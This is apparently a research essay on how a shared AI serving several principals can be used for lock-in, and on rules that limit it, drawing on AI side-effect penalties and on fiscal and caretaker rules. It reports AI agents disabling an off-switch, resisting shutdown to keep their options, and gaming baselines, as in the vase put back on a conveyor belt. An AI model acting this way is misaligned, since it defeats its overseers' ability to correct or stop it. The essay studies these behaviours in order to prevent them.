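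Earlier methods penalized the AI only for losing the ability to return to its starting state. The penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an AI that had to break one vase had no reason to spare the others. Averaging reachability over all states fixes this, because each additional broken vase makes more states unreachable and so raises the penalty.

Some irreversible actions are right, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, an example from Krakovna and colleagues. A flat ban on irreversible actions would stop the AI from breaking the eggs. A penalty on such actions lets the AI break the eggs if the omelette is worth it, but still leads it to walk around a vase in its way, because the detour takes only a few seconds.

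The shrinking factor matters when rules are layered, as in Kawai and Li's model. If each step multiplies R by 0.9, a system that a successor could replace in one step has an R of 0.9, and one that takes ten steps has an R of 0.35. Without the shrinking factor, both would count as fully reachable, and the AI could add layers of rules that make the system harder to replace without lowering R.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of goals. Under their method, attainable utility preservation, an action a earns

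R(a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

where R(a) is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ(a) is how well the AI could still achieve goal i after taking the action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In a shared AI, the goals could be those of the different principals. When the AI commits all 100 units to A, for example, the amount it could still achieve for B falls from 120 to 0.

The vertical bars mean that the AI is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an AI that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that. In their tests, the full version left its off-switch alone, while an agent using relative reachability disabled it. The same feature would discourage a shared AI from quietly building up power for A, but also from buying extra computing time that every successor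 could use.

### Standing in for an unknown successor

Nobody may know what next year's principals will want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, deal with a similar uncertainty by imagining that an unknown second task will follow the current one in the same environment. When the current task ends, the AI earns an extra

β · Σ F(i)·Vᵢ

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ is how well the AI could do it from where things now stand. An AI that has broken the vase loses the reward for every task that involves putting flowers in it.

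On its own, this reward makes the AI meddle. In one test, the AI took sushi off a conveyor belt before it reached a hungry diner, because no future task could use the sushi once it was eaten. A shared AI might similarly try to stop Birch from using its own steel. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by capping the AI's credit for each future task at the level it could have reached if it had done nothing in the meantime. Since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, the AI no longer gains by taking it.

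With this correction, the AI caused no side effects in the three grids where the reward could be calculated exactly. An AI that used a neural network to estimate the reward was less reliable. In the hardest grid it caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an AI with no extra reward. An AI that earned a reward only for being able to return to its starting state also caused three. Its task required collecting coins, which was irreversible, so it lost that reward anyway and had no reason to avoid side effects.

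In the 100-unit example, β should be above about 0.28 for a foreseeing planner to leave a unit open. In this extension of the method, a future task is a request from A or B next year, and each open unit can meet requests worth 1.2 from either. Committing a unit is worth 0.70 to the planner, and leaving it open is worth 0.36 + 1.2β.

But suppose that open units lose value and will be worth only 0.8 next year. Committing them now is then the better choice for the two principals together. The AI compares 0.70 with 0.24 + 0.8β, and wrongly waits if β is above about 0.58. The best value is

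β = q·(2w − 1)

where w is A's weight now and q is the chance that A's and B's weights will swap. With this β, the AI commits a unit exactly when an open one would be worth less next year. For the 100 units, with a certain swap, β is 0.4.

The same β makes a non-foreseeing planner too cautious, because that planner needs no correction. It would hold on to units even if they were about to lose a third of their value. An AI that has been through the corrigibility transformation has the same problem, so a designer who combines the two methods should expect some waste.

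That waste comes with protection from lobbying. With β at 0.4, A has to exaggerate the units' value by nearly 90%, instead of a little over 20%, to get a non-foreseeing planner to commit them. Other principals are much more likely to notice an exaggeration that large.

An AI with this reward might try to prevent the principals from switching it off, because it could not do next year's tasks if they did. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the general argument that agents which preserve their options will tend to avoid shutdown. The correction for meddling helps a little, because if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, the AI gets no credit for tasks it could do only by surviving. But it gets no penalty for surviving either, so its ordinary goal could still lead it to resist shutdown.

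### Who writes the list of tasks

Krakovna and colleagues give every possible state the same probability of being the next goal. They leave better choices to later research, and suggest learning the list of possible goals from human feedback. The designers of a shared AI would then have to decide whose feedback to use.

Suppose the AI could reconfigure the computers to run A's software slightly better and B's not at all. If a fraction f of the listed tasks come from A, the AI's penalty for this is β × 1.2 × (1 − f) per unit. The penalty is 0.6β if the list is split evenly between A and B, but 0.06β if A's managers write 95% of the list, in which case a very small benefit to A will outweigh it. A penalty that A helped to write can therefore favour A while appearing to protect everyone.

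Equal probabilities are not fully neutral, because someone still has to choose how to describe the possible states. If the description lists a thousand kinds of warehouse and one laboratory, giving each the same probability would mostly protect warehouses.

Random goals might avoid the argument. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals could make their AI careful, and they take this as evidence that an action that harms one goal tends to harm many others. I doubt the result carries over to a shared AI. Nearly every goal in a small grid requires the AI to move freely, but a random goal in a real business is unlikely to depend on whether Birch can build a laboratory.

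*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility preservation by letting any set of overseers score the AI's actions and by raising the penalty after harmful outcomes. Each principal of a shared AI could appoint one of these overseers. Raising the penalty after harm would work less well against lock-in, though, because the harm may appear only after the principals' weights have changed, when it is too late to reverse the action.

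### Waiting and small steps

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Suppose that planning permission for Birch's laboratory lapses in December unless the AI renews it. Each of the three penalty methods compares the AI's actions with doing nothing, so the AI incurs no penalty for letting the permission lapse. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, because they don't count an outcome as a side effect if it would have happened without the AI. But it lets Ash lock Birch out by persuading the AI not to renew the permission.

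A designer could define the default as routine upkeep, such as renewing permits and paying for storage. The AI would then incur a penalty for neglecting these tasks. The principals would have to agree on what counts as routine, and an incumbent would have reason to keep Birch's permit off the list.

An incumbent might also try to split one large step into many small ones. This doesn't avoid a penalty that adds up across steps, because committing 100 units one at a time reduces the options by as much as committing them all at once. Under Turner and colleagues' formula, the total penalty can be about five times as large when the step is split, because each penalty is divided by the options that remain. Splitting does get around a per-step threshold, such as a rule that the AI must ask before it commits more than ten units. A threshold on the running total would prevent this.

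Actions with delayed effects are harder to deal with. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI that has to open a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A method that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment penalizes the AI for the future damage to the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once outside, the AI has no reason to close it, because the vase will now break by default. The same problem would arise with a free trial that turns into a ten-year contract unless someone cancels it. The method would penalize the AI once, for signing up, and then give it no reason to cancel.

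Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the present with a world in which the AI had never acted. That comparison has its own problem, which the 2018 paper illustrates with a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would break, so the robot can rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

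### From grids to language models

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward all began with simple agents in small grids, although Overman and Bayati designed their extension for agents based on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents during testing rather than training.

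Some recent work classifies such an agent's individual actions by how reversible they are. *POLAR* (2026) gives an action the maximum score if another action can undo it, a lower score if the agent can only compensate for it at a loss, and zero if it is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has taken a step it cannot cleanly undo, better planning cannot remove the resulting loss. It recommends making tools reversible by default and delaying irreversible steps.

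This is good advice for a single user who may change their mind. With several principals, it also matters who would pay to undo the action. A contract with a 20% exit fee might score 0.8 out of 1 for reversibility, but if Birch has to pay the fee, it may keep the contract, and Ash will have locked Birch in.

AI developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to "take extra care" with actions that may be impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also says the model should do nothing if two of the document's most fundamental rules conflict. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other subjects, such as how models should talk to teenagers.

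"Extra care" will probably prevent accidents, but it gives the model no way to weigh Ash's warehouse against what Birch might want next year. Another rule in the same document could make lock-in more attractive. When two instructions have equal authority, the later one overrides the earlier one. If Ash and Birch are both ordinary users, Birch can cancel anything that Ash has requested and the AI has not yet done. This protects Birch's choices next year but gives Ash a reason to finish things before Birch can cancel them.

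The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called *Claude's Constitution*, which says that humanity needs to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes" in the transition to powerful AI. As quoted in California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the document also says that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI similarly commits not to let its models be used for "eroding participation in civic processes".

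These rules could stop an incumbent from using a shared AI to seize permanent control. They are less likely to stop Ash, which holds its weight of 0.7 legitimately and is asking for an ordinary warehouse. The rules might not apply at all, since Anthropic says some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution, and a system built to serve several firms or governments could be one of them.

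Anyone who can amend an AI's constitution can also weaken it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi argues that it is much too early to make Claude's constitution hard to change, and asks who controls the amendments. A shared AI's penalty for closing off options has the same weakness. While Ash still has a weight of 0.7, it could have the penalty removed by setting β to zero, then build the warehouse. Birch could restore the penalty afterwards, but the warehouse would already be built.

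## Rules that make lock-in harder or less attractive

Ash can set β to zero only if its agreement with Birch lets the leading principal change the AI alone. If the change also required Birch's signature, the penalty would stay in place. Some rules, like this one, make hurried action harder, while others give the incumbent less reason to hurry by leaving it with less to lose.

### Consent for irreversible steps

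Suppose A needs B's consent to commit any of the 100 units of computing time. B will refuse, because it expects 120 next year and A can offer at most 100. The units stay uncommitted, and the principals avoid wasting 20.

Now suppose that a unit committed today is worth 1 to either principal, but an open unit will be worth only 0.8 next year. Committing the units now is then better for the two principals together. B expects 80 from waiting, so A can get B's consent by letting the AI commit 85 units to B's projects and 15 to A's. B's promise to share next year's units was hard to believe, but this deal needs no trust because the AI commits both parts on the same day.

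The veto prevents waste in both cases, but B gets nearly everything. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* (Grüner, 2017) describes the same problem in parliaments. In Grüner's model, which builds on Alesina and Tabellini's, a government needs a supermajority to borrow more than a set amount. For any strict spending limit, some supermajority rule does better, because both parties can see when spending is urgent. But the opposition then has the most power when borrowing would be most useful, and can demand changes to what the money pays for. Grüner's example is the Republican attempt to use the 2013 budget to stop President Obama's health-care law.

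If the two camps are nearly equal in size, this bargaining can make society better off by moderating the mix of spending. But a small opposition may pull spending away from what most people want. Grüner therefore suggests a threshold low enough that a government with a large majority can act alone. Giving a veto to every principal of a shared AI, including one with a weight of 0.02, would instead require unanimity.

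The right threshold also depends on how much the principals care about the future. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a large group that votes repeatedly on an irreversible step. The fraction of members who would gain from the step in the short run changes between votes. Under simple majority rule, the group takes the step too easily, because the rule doesn't account for the value of being able to decide later.

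Suppose the fraction who would gain is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. Their formula then gives a best threshold of about 76% if members value the next period 0.9 times as much as this one, and about 59% if they value it half as much.

Moldovanu and Rosar find that a voting threshold that is too low can do much more harm than one that is too high. Under simple majority rule, members may vote for the step only because they expect the others to take it soon anyway, even if they would all be better off never taking it. A high enough threshold removes that expectation. However, everyone in this model has the same prospects after today's vote, whereas A and B know which of them is about to lose influence.

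A high threshold can also make voters rush. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) agree that the best rule for an irreversible project is a supermajority, but find that it can lead voters to approve a project they would have postponed under a simple majority. A likely reason is that they doubt they could reach the threshold again later. Delay is a drawback too. In the committee experiments, groups that needed four votes out of five hardly borrowed, but they rejected nearly half of their budgets.

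### Spending limits and their exceptions

The principals could instead limit how many units the AI may commit each year. This would restrain A without giving B a veto. Many governments have adopted such limits for their own budgets. Halac and Yared (2014) note in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* that the number of countries with fiscal rules rose from 7 in 1990 to 80 in 2009.

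In Tabellini and Alesina's model, voters all favour a balanced-budget rule until they know who will be in the majority. The majority then wants the rule to bind later majorities but not itself. Setting a later start date does not help, because whoever is in the majority by then can repeal the rule. The principals could require a larger majority for repeal, but the rule would then be hard to suspend in an emergency.

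Halac and Yared study this trade-off between commitment and flexibility. The government in their model gives too much weight to current spending, and only it knows how urgent its needs are. They note that the size of this bias can represent the chance that a policymaker will still be in government later. A rule could prescribe the right spending for each case if everyone could see the needs, and a government without the bias would need no rule.

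The simple borrowing game from the discussion of strategic debt illustrates the trade-off, though these numbers are not from their paper. Suppose that in an emergency, first-term spending is worth 1.5 times as much as usual. A planner sure of staying in office would borrow nothing in normal times and 0.38 in an emergency. An incumbent with an even chance of re-election would borrow 0.60 in normal times and 0.80 in an emergency.

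An exception for emergencies fails if the incumbent decides what counts as one, because the incumbent will declare an emergency every term. The best single cap for all circumstances is about 0.22 if half of all terms have an emergency, and 0.05 if one in ten does. The 0.22 cap is too loose in normal times and too tight in emergencies.

From 1969 to 2009, Germany's constitution limited the federal deficit to the amount of public investment. But the government could decide for itself that economic circumstances justified an exception, and the meaning of "investment" was vague. Grüner reports that the constitutional court argued in 1989 that the rule was useless because debt had kept rising. A shared AI's principals would have similar disputes about which commitments were irreversible.

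An outside court may not be available, but *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) shows how governments might respect a deficit limit without one. Each government keeps to the limit because breaking it would start a period of overspending by its successors, though it may break the limit anyway in a severe crisis. This deterrent works only if incumbents want later governments to spend well. A gets nothing from B's projects, so the threat that B will overspend next year would not restrain A.

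Parties can override most fiscal rules by consensus. *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips* (Piguillem and Riboni, 2021) shows that such rules can still work, because they determine what happens if the parties disagree. The opposition can trade its consent for spending it wants, and under some conditions this slows the growth of debt. When the parties are highly polarised, harsh rules such as a government shutdown give the opposition the most power and lead to less debt. The equivalent for a shared AI might be to stop all new work until the principals agree. That would strengthen B's position, but two stubborn principals could leave the AI idle for months.

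### Caretaker periods

A caretaker rule applies only shortly before a possible handover. Once Australia's House of Representatives is dissolved for an election, the government avoids major decisions that are likely to commit its successor. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* explains that this is because nobody can hold ministers to account in the normal way after the dissolution, and because the government may be about to change.

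Officials decide whether a contract is too big to sign by considering its value, whether it is routine, and whether it "entrenches a policy, program or administrative structure" that the parties disagree about. If a contract cannot wait, they can add a clause that lets an incoming government end it. If a major decision is unavoidable, the minister usually consults the opposition but does not need its agreement.

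British practice is similar. Under the government's *General election guidance 2024* (2024), ministers should postpone decisions on which a new government might want to take a different view, including large or contentious contracts, unless postponement would harm the national interest or waste public money. This exception suits the 100 units. The AI would wait if open units were going to gain value and could commit them if they were about to lose it. But somebody has to judge which case applies, and A has a reason to exaggerate the harm of waiting.

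Caretaker rules can also give ministers an excuse to delay something they should do. In April 2017, the British government was under a court order to publish an air-quality plan and had asked for an extension to 9 May. Landmark Chambers' *Had we but world enough and time* recounts that the government then called an election and, citing the pre-election restrictions, asked to publish a draft on 30 June and the final plan on 15 September.

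The easiest way around the Australian rule is to act before it takes effect. Ministers may make a decision just before the dissolution and announce it during the caretaker period. By convention the prime minister chooses when to request the dissolution, so the government knows when the restrictions will begin. Courts cannot enforce the conventions, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes as "not legally binding".

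For the 100 units, the caretaker period would have to start while A still put its chance of losing influence below 17%, because above that level A already prefers to commit. That could be many months before the weights change. If the weights change every year and the caretaker period lasts three months, the AI will be unable to make long-term commitments a quarter of the time.

### Cancelling late decisions

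In the United States, an incoming government can cancel some of its predecessor's late decisions. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, federal agencies must send new rules to Congress, which has about 60 working days to start overturning them through a special procedure. A resolution to overturn a rule needs only a simple majority in each house, and senators cannot filibuster it. The president must then sign it, or Congress must override a veto.

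If an agency submits a rule too close to the end of a session, Congress gets a new review period in the next one. By then, voters may have replaced both Congress and the president. An outgoing administration therefore cannot escape review by waiting until the last few weeks.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) counts 43 overturned rules:

| Years | Rules overturned |
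|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 1 |
| 2017–2018 | 16 |
| 2021–2022 | 3 |
| 2025–2026 | 23 |

Each of these periods began as the presidency passed from one party to the other. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, dates 20 of the latest 23 overturned rules to the last months of the Biden administration, between September 2024 and January 2025 (*FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*). But by mid-2025 Congress had overturned only 36 of more than 91,000 rules, according to *The Congressional Review Act* by the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation. The Act may also have deterred agencies from issuing some late rules, which these counts would not include.

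Cancellation would deter A from committing units if B could take back all of them. If A kept the upper hand, committing would be worth 100 to A and waiting would be worth 120. If A lost it, both would be worth nothing, so A would wait. If B could take back only some of the units, A would still risk less by waiting than it would without cancellation, and its possible gain from waiting would be the same.

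| Share of committed units that B can take back | Chance of a shift above which A commits |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Half | 29% |
| 90% | 67% |
| All | Never |

Congress can treat a rule as though it had never taken effect, but it cannot give firms back the money they spent complying. B likewise cannot recover computing time that A's project has already used. A would therefore try to use the units before the cancellation period ended, or choose actions that leave nothing to recover, such as deleting data. A delay between the AI's decision and its first irreversible step would help, but it would also slow down useful projects.

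Agencies also have a reason to finish before the late period begins. For the 2025 session, the late period began around 19 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning...* (2026). Officials cannot know the exact date in advance, because it depends on when the session ends. A cautious administration has to finish even earlier, when it knows less about whether it will lose. The principals of a shared AI could get the same effect by choosing the cut-off date at random after the handover.

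A power to cancel rules can itself be used for lock-in. Once Congress has overturned a rule, agencies cannot issue a substantially similar one unless a new law authorises it. A majority that expects to lose the next election can use this restriction to bind its successors.

Congress has also found ways to reach older decisions. An agency may not have submitted a decision to Congress because it did not consider the decision a rule. If GAO concludes that it was a rule, the Senate may count the review period from the day GAO's opinion appears in the Congressional Record. In May 2025, the Senate voted to treat three Environmental Protection Agency waivers on California's vehicle standards as rules, and Congress then overturned them (Ballotpedia, 2025). One dated from April 2023. GAO's list also includes an Alaskan land plan from 2022. Susan Dudley and Steve Balla of the GW Regulatory Studies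 Center wrote in April 2026 that Congress had begun to use the Act "in unanticipated ways". If A feared that B might reopen old decisions in this way, even A's ordinary long-term projects would become risky.

The successor also needs enough power to use the Congressional Review Act. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 resolutions that presidents had vetoed by December 2025. If a shared AI's rules required two-thirds of the total weight to cancel a commitment, a successor with a weight of 0.6 could not cancel one alone.

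### Leaving the incumbent with less to lose

A will wait without any restriction if a rule guarantees it as much as B would have to promise in a bargain. When the shift has probability q, that is a share of next year's units of at least

1 − 1/(6q)

which is five-sixths when the shift is certain, two-thirds when its chance is one half, and zero when its chance is one in six.

The rule should guarantee a share rather than a fixed amount. If it guaranteed A 100 next year, A could get the AI to commit 16 units now and still collect 100 from the other 84, which will be worth 100.8 by then. With a guaranteed share of five-sixths, A gains nothing by doing this, because each unit committed now reduces the total from which A's share is taken.

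A minimum weight is different from a minimum share. In the basic example, the AI gives every open unit to whichever principal has the larger weight, so a guaranteed weight of 0.45 would be worth nothing to A. The same guarantee would be worth much more in the logarithmic version.

| A's weight next year | What a foreseeing planner does now | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Commits 70 units to A | 70 | 36 |
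| 0.45 | Waits | 54 | 66 |
| 0.58 | Waits | 70 | 50 |

With a guaranteed weight of 0.45, the AI has no reason of its own to commit early. B gets 30 more units than with no guarantee, but A gets 16 fewer, so A's managers have a reason to lobby for lock-in. A guarantee of 0.58 gives A the same 70 units as with no guarantee and gives B 14 more.

Gradual change can also remove the AI's motive for lock-in in the logarithmic case. Suppose the AI receives 100 units each year, and A's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.3. A planner that foresees both steps waits in both years, but it would commit 70 units to A if the weight fell from 0.7 to 0.3 at once. With the gradual change, B has to wait another year to have more weight than A, and A can use that year to argue against the second step.

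Under all of these guarantees, A keeps its share even if it stops contributing to the AI's costs or its needs shrink. B may try to get around a guarantee by admitting new principals who share B's aims, or by giving A computing time at hours when it is useless to A. The agreement would have to specify whether new principals can dilute a guarantee, and include some measure of what the computing time is worth to A.

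The other principals could also pay A to wait. Since A cannot rely on B's promise to pay after the weights have changed, they would have to place the payment with an outside trustee beforehand. But if A can collect 100 for leaving units open, it may propose projects it doesn't want just so the others will pay it to drop them. Agreeing on a fixed compensation formula before A proposes anything would give it less reason to do this.

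### Changing who may lead next

Another option is to give the other principals a say in whether A may compete to lead again, while A is still partway through its time in the lead. *Midterm Reviews and Democratic Resilience* (Gersbach, 2026) proposes this for elected politicians. In its model, candidates differ in ability, and incumbents can make their policies harder to reverse. Voters may then re-elect a weak incumbent because the losses from a change would outweigh the benefits of a better replacement.

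Under a midterm review, voters decide during the term whether the incumbent may stand again. If they say no, the incumbent cannot use high reversal costs to win the next election. In the model, the reviews never make voters worse off, and voters benefit when a review removes a weak incumbent who would otherwise have stayed in office. Gersbach also extends the model to governments whose members raise reversal costs together, and finds that they do so less when the whole cabinet is reviewed.

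The reviews target incumbents who want to stay, and could make strategic lock-in worse. Suppose A thinks it has only a 10% chance of losing influence, so it leaves the 100 units open. If A fails a review, its chance of losing becomes 100%, and it will want to commit everything left. The principals could start a caretaker period as soon as A fails, but if A expected to fail, it would commit the units before the vote.

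A higher hurdle for re-election has a similar drawback. Gersbach, Muller and Tejada (2021) find that requiring incumbents to win more than half the vote can reduce polarisation and raise welfare. In their model, bigger reforms cost more, so incumbents have reason to be moderate. But the higher hurdle also makes incumbents more likely to lose, and an incumbent who can build a bridge, or sign a contract with a fixed exit fee, may respond by locking in more.

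### When the principals will agree to a rule

If A and B each had an even chance of leading first, both would agree not to rush, as the bargaining example showed. The odds don't have to be exactly even, but they do have to be close.

Suppose the principals are considering a simple ban on early commitments. One of them will lead this year, and the other is certain to lead next year. Without the ban, this year's leader will get 100 and the other nothing. With it, this year's leader gets nothing and the other gets 120. If A's chance of leading first is p, A prefers the ban when

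120·(1 − p) > 100·p

which means when p is below about 55%. B prefers it when p is above about 45%. Both will sign only if p is between those two figures. The unanimous support for a balanced budget in Tabellini and Alesina's model is similarly fragile. It can disappear if the majority's likely preferences in the first period differ from those in the second.

A ban would be much easier to pass if it also guaranteed this year's leader five-sixths of the later units. The leader would get 100 and the other principal would get 20, so both would gain on average unless they were already certain who would lead. They could therefore agree to this version even when they were fairly sure.

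The guarantee leaves whoever leads second with 20 units instead of 120. The principals are most likely to have even odds when they draft their first agreement, before they have set the starting weights, and they can then pass the ban without any guarantee. If they wait until A is ahead and sure to lose the lead, B will have to give up five-sixths of next year's units to get A to sign.
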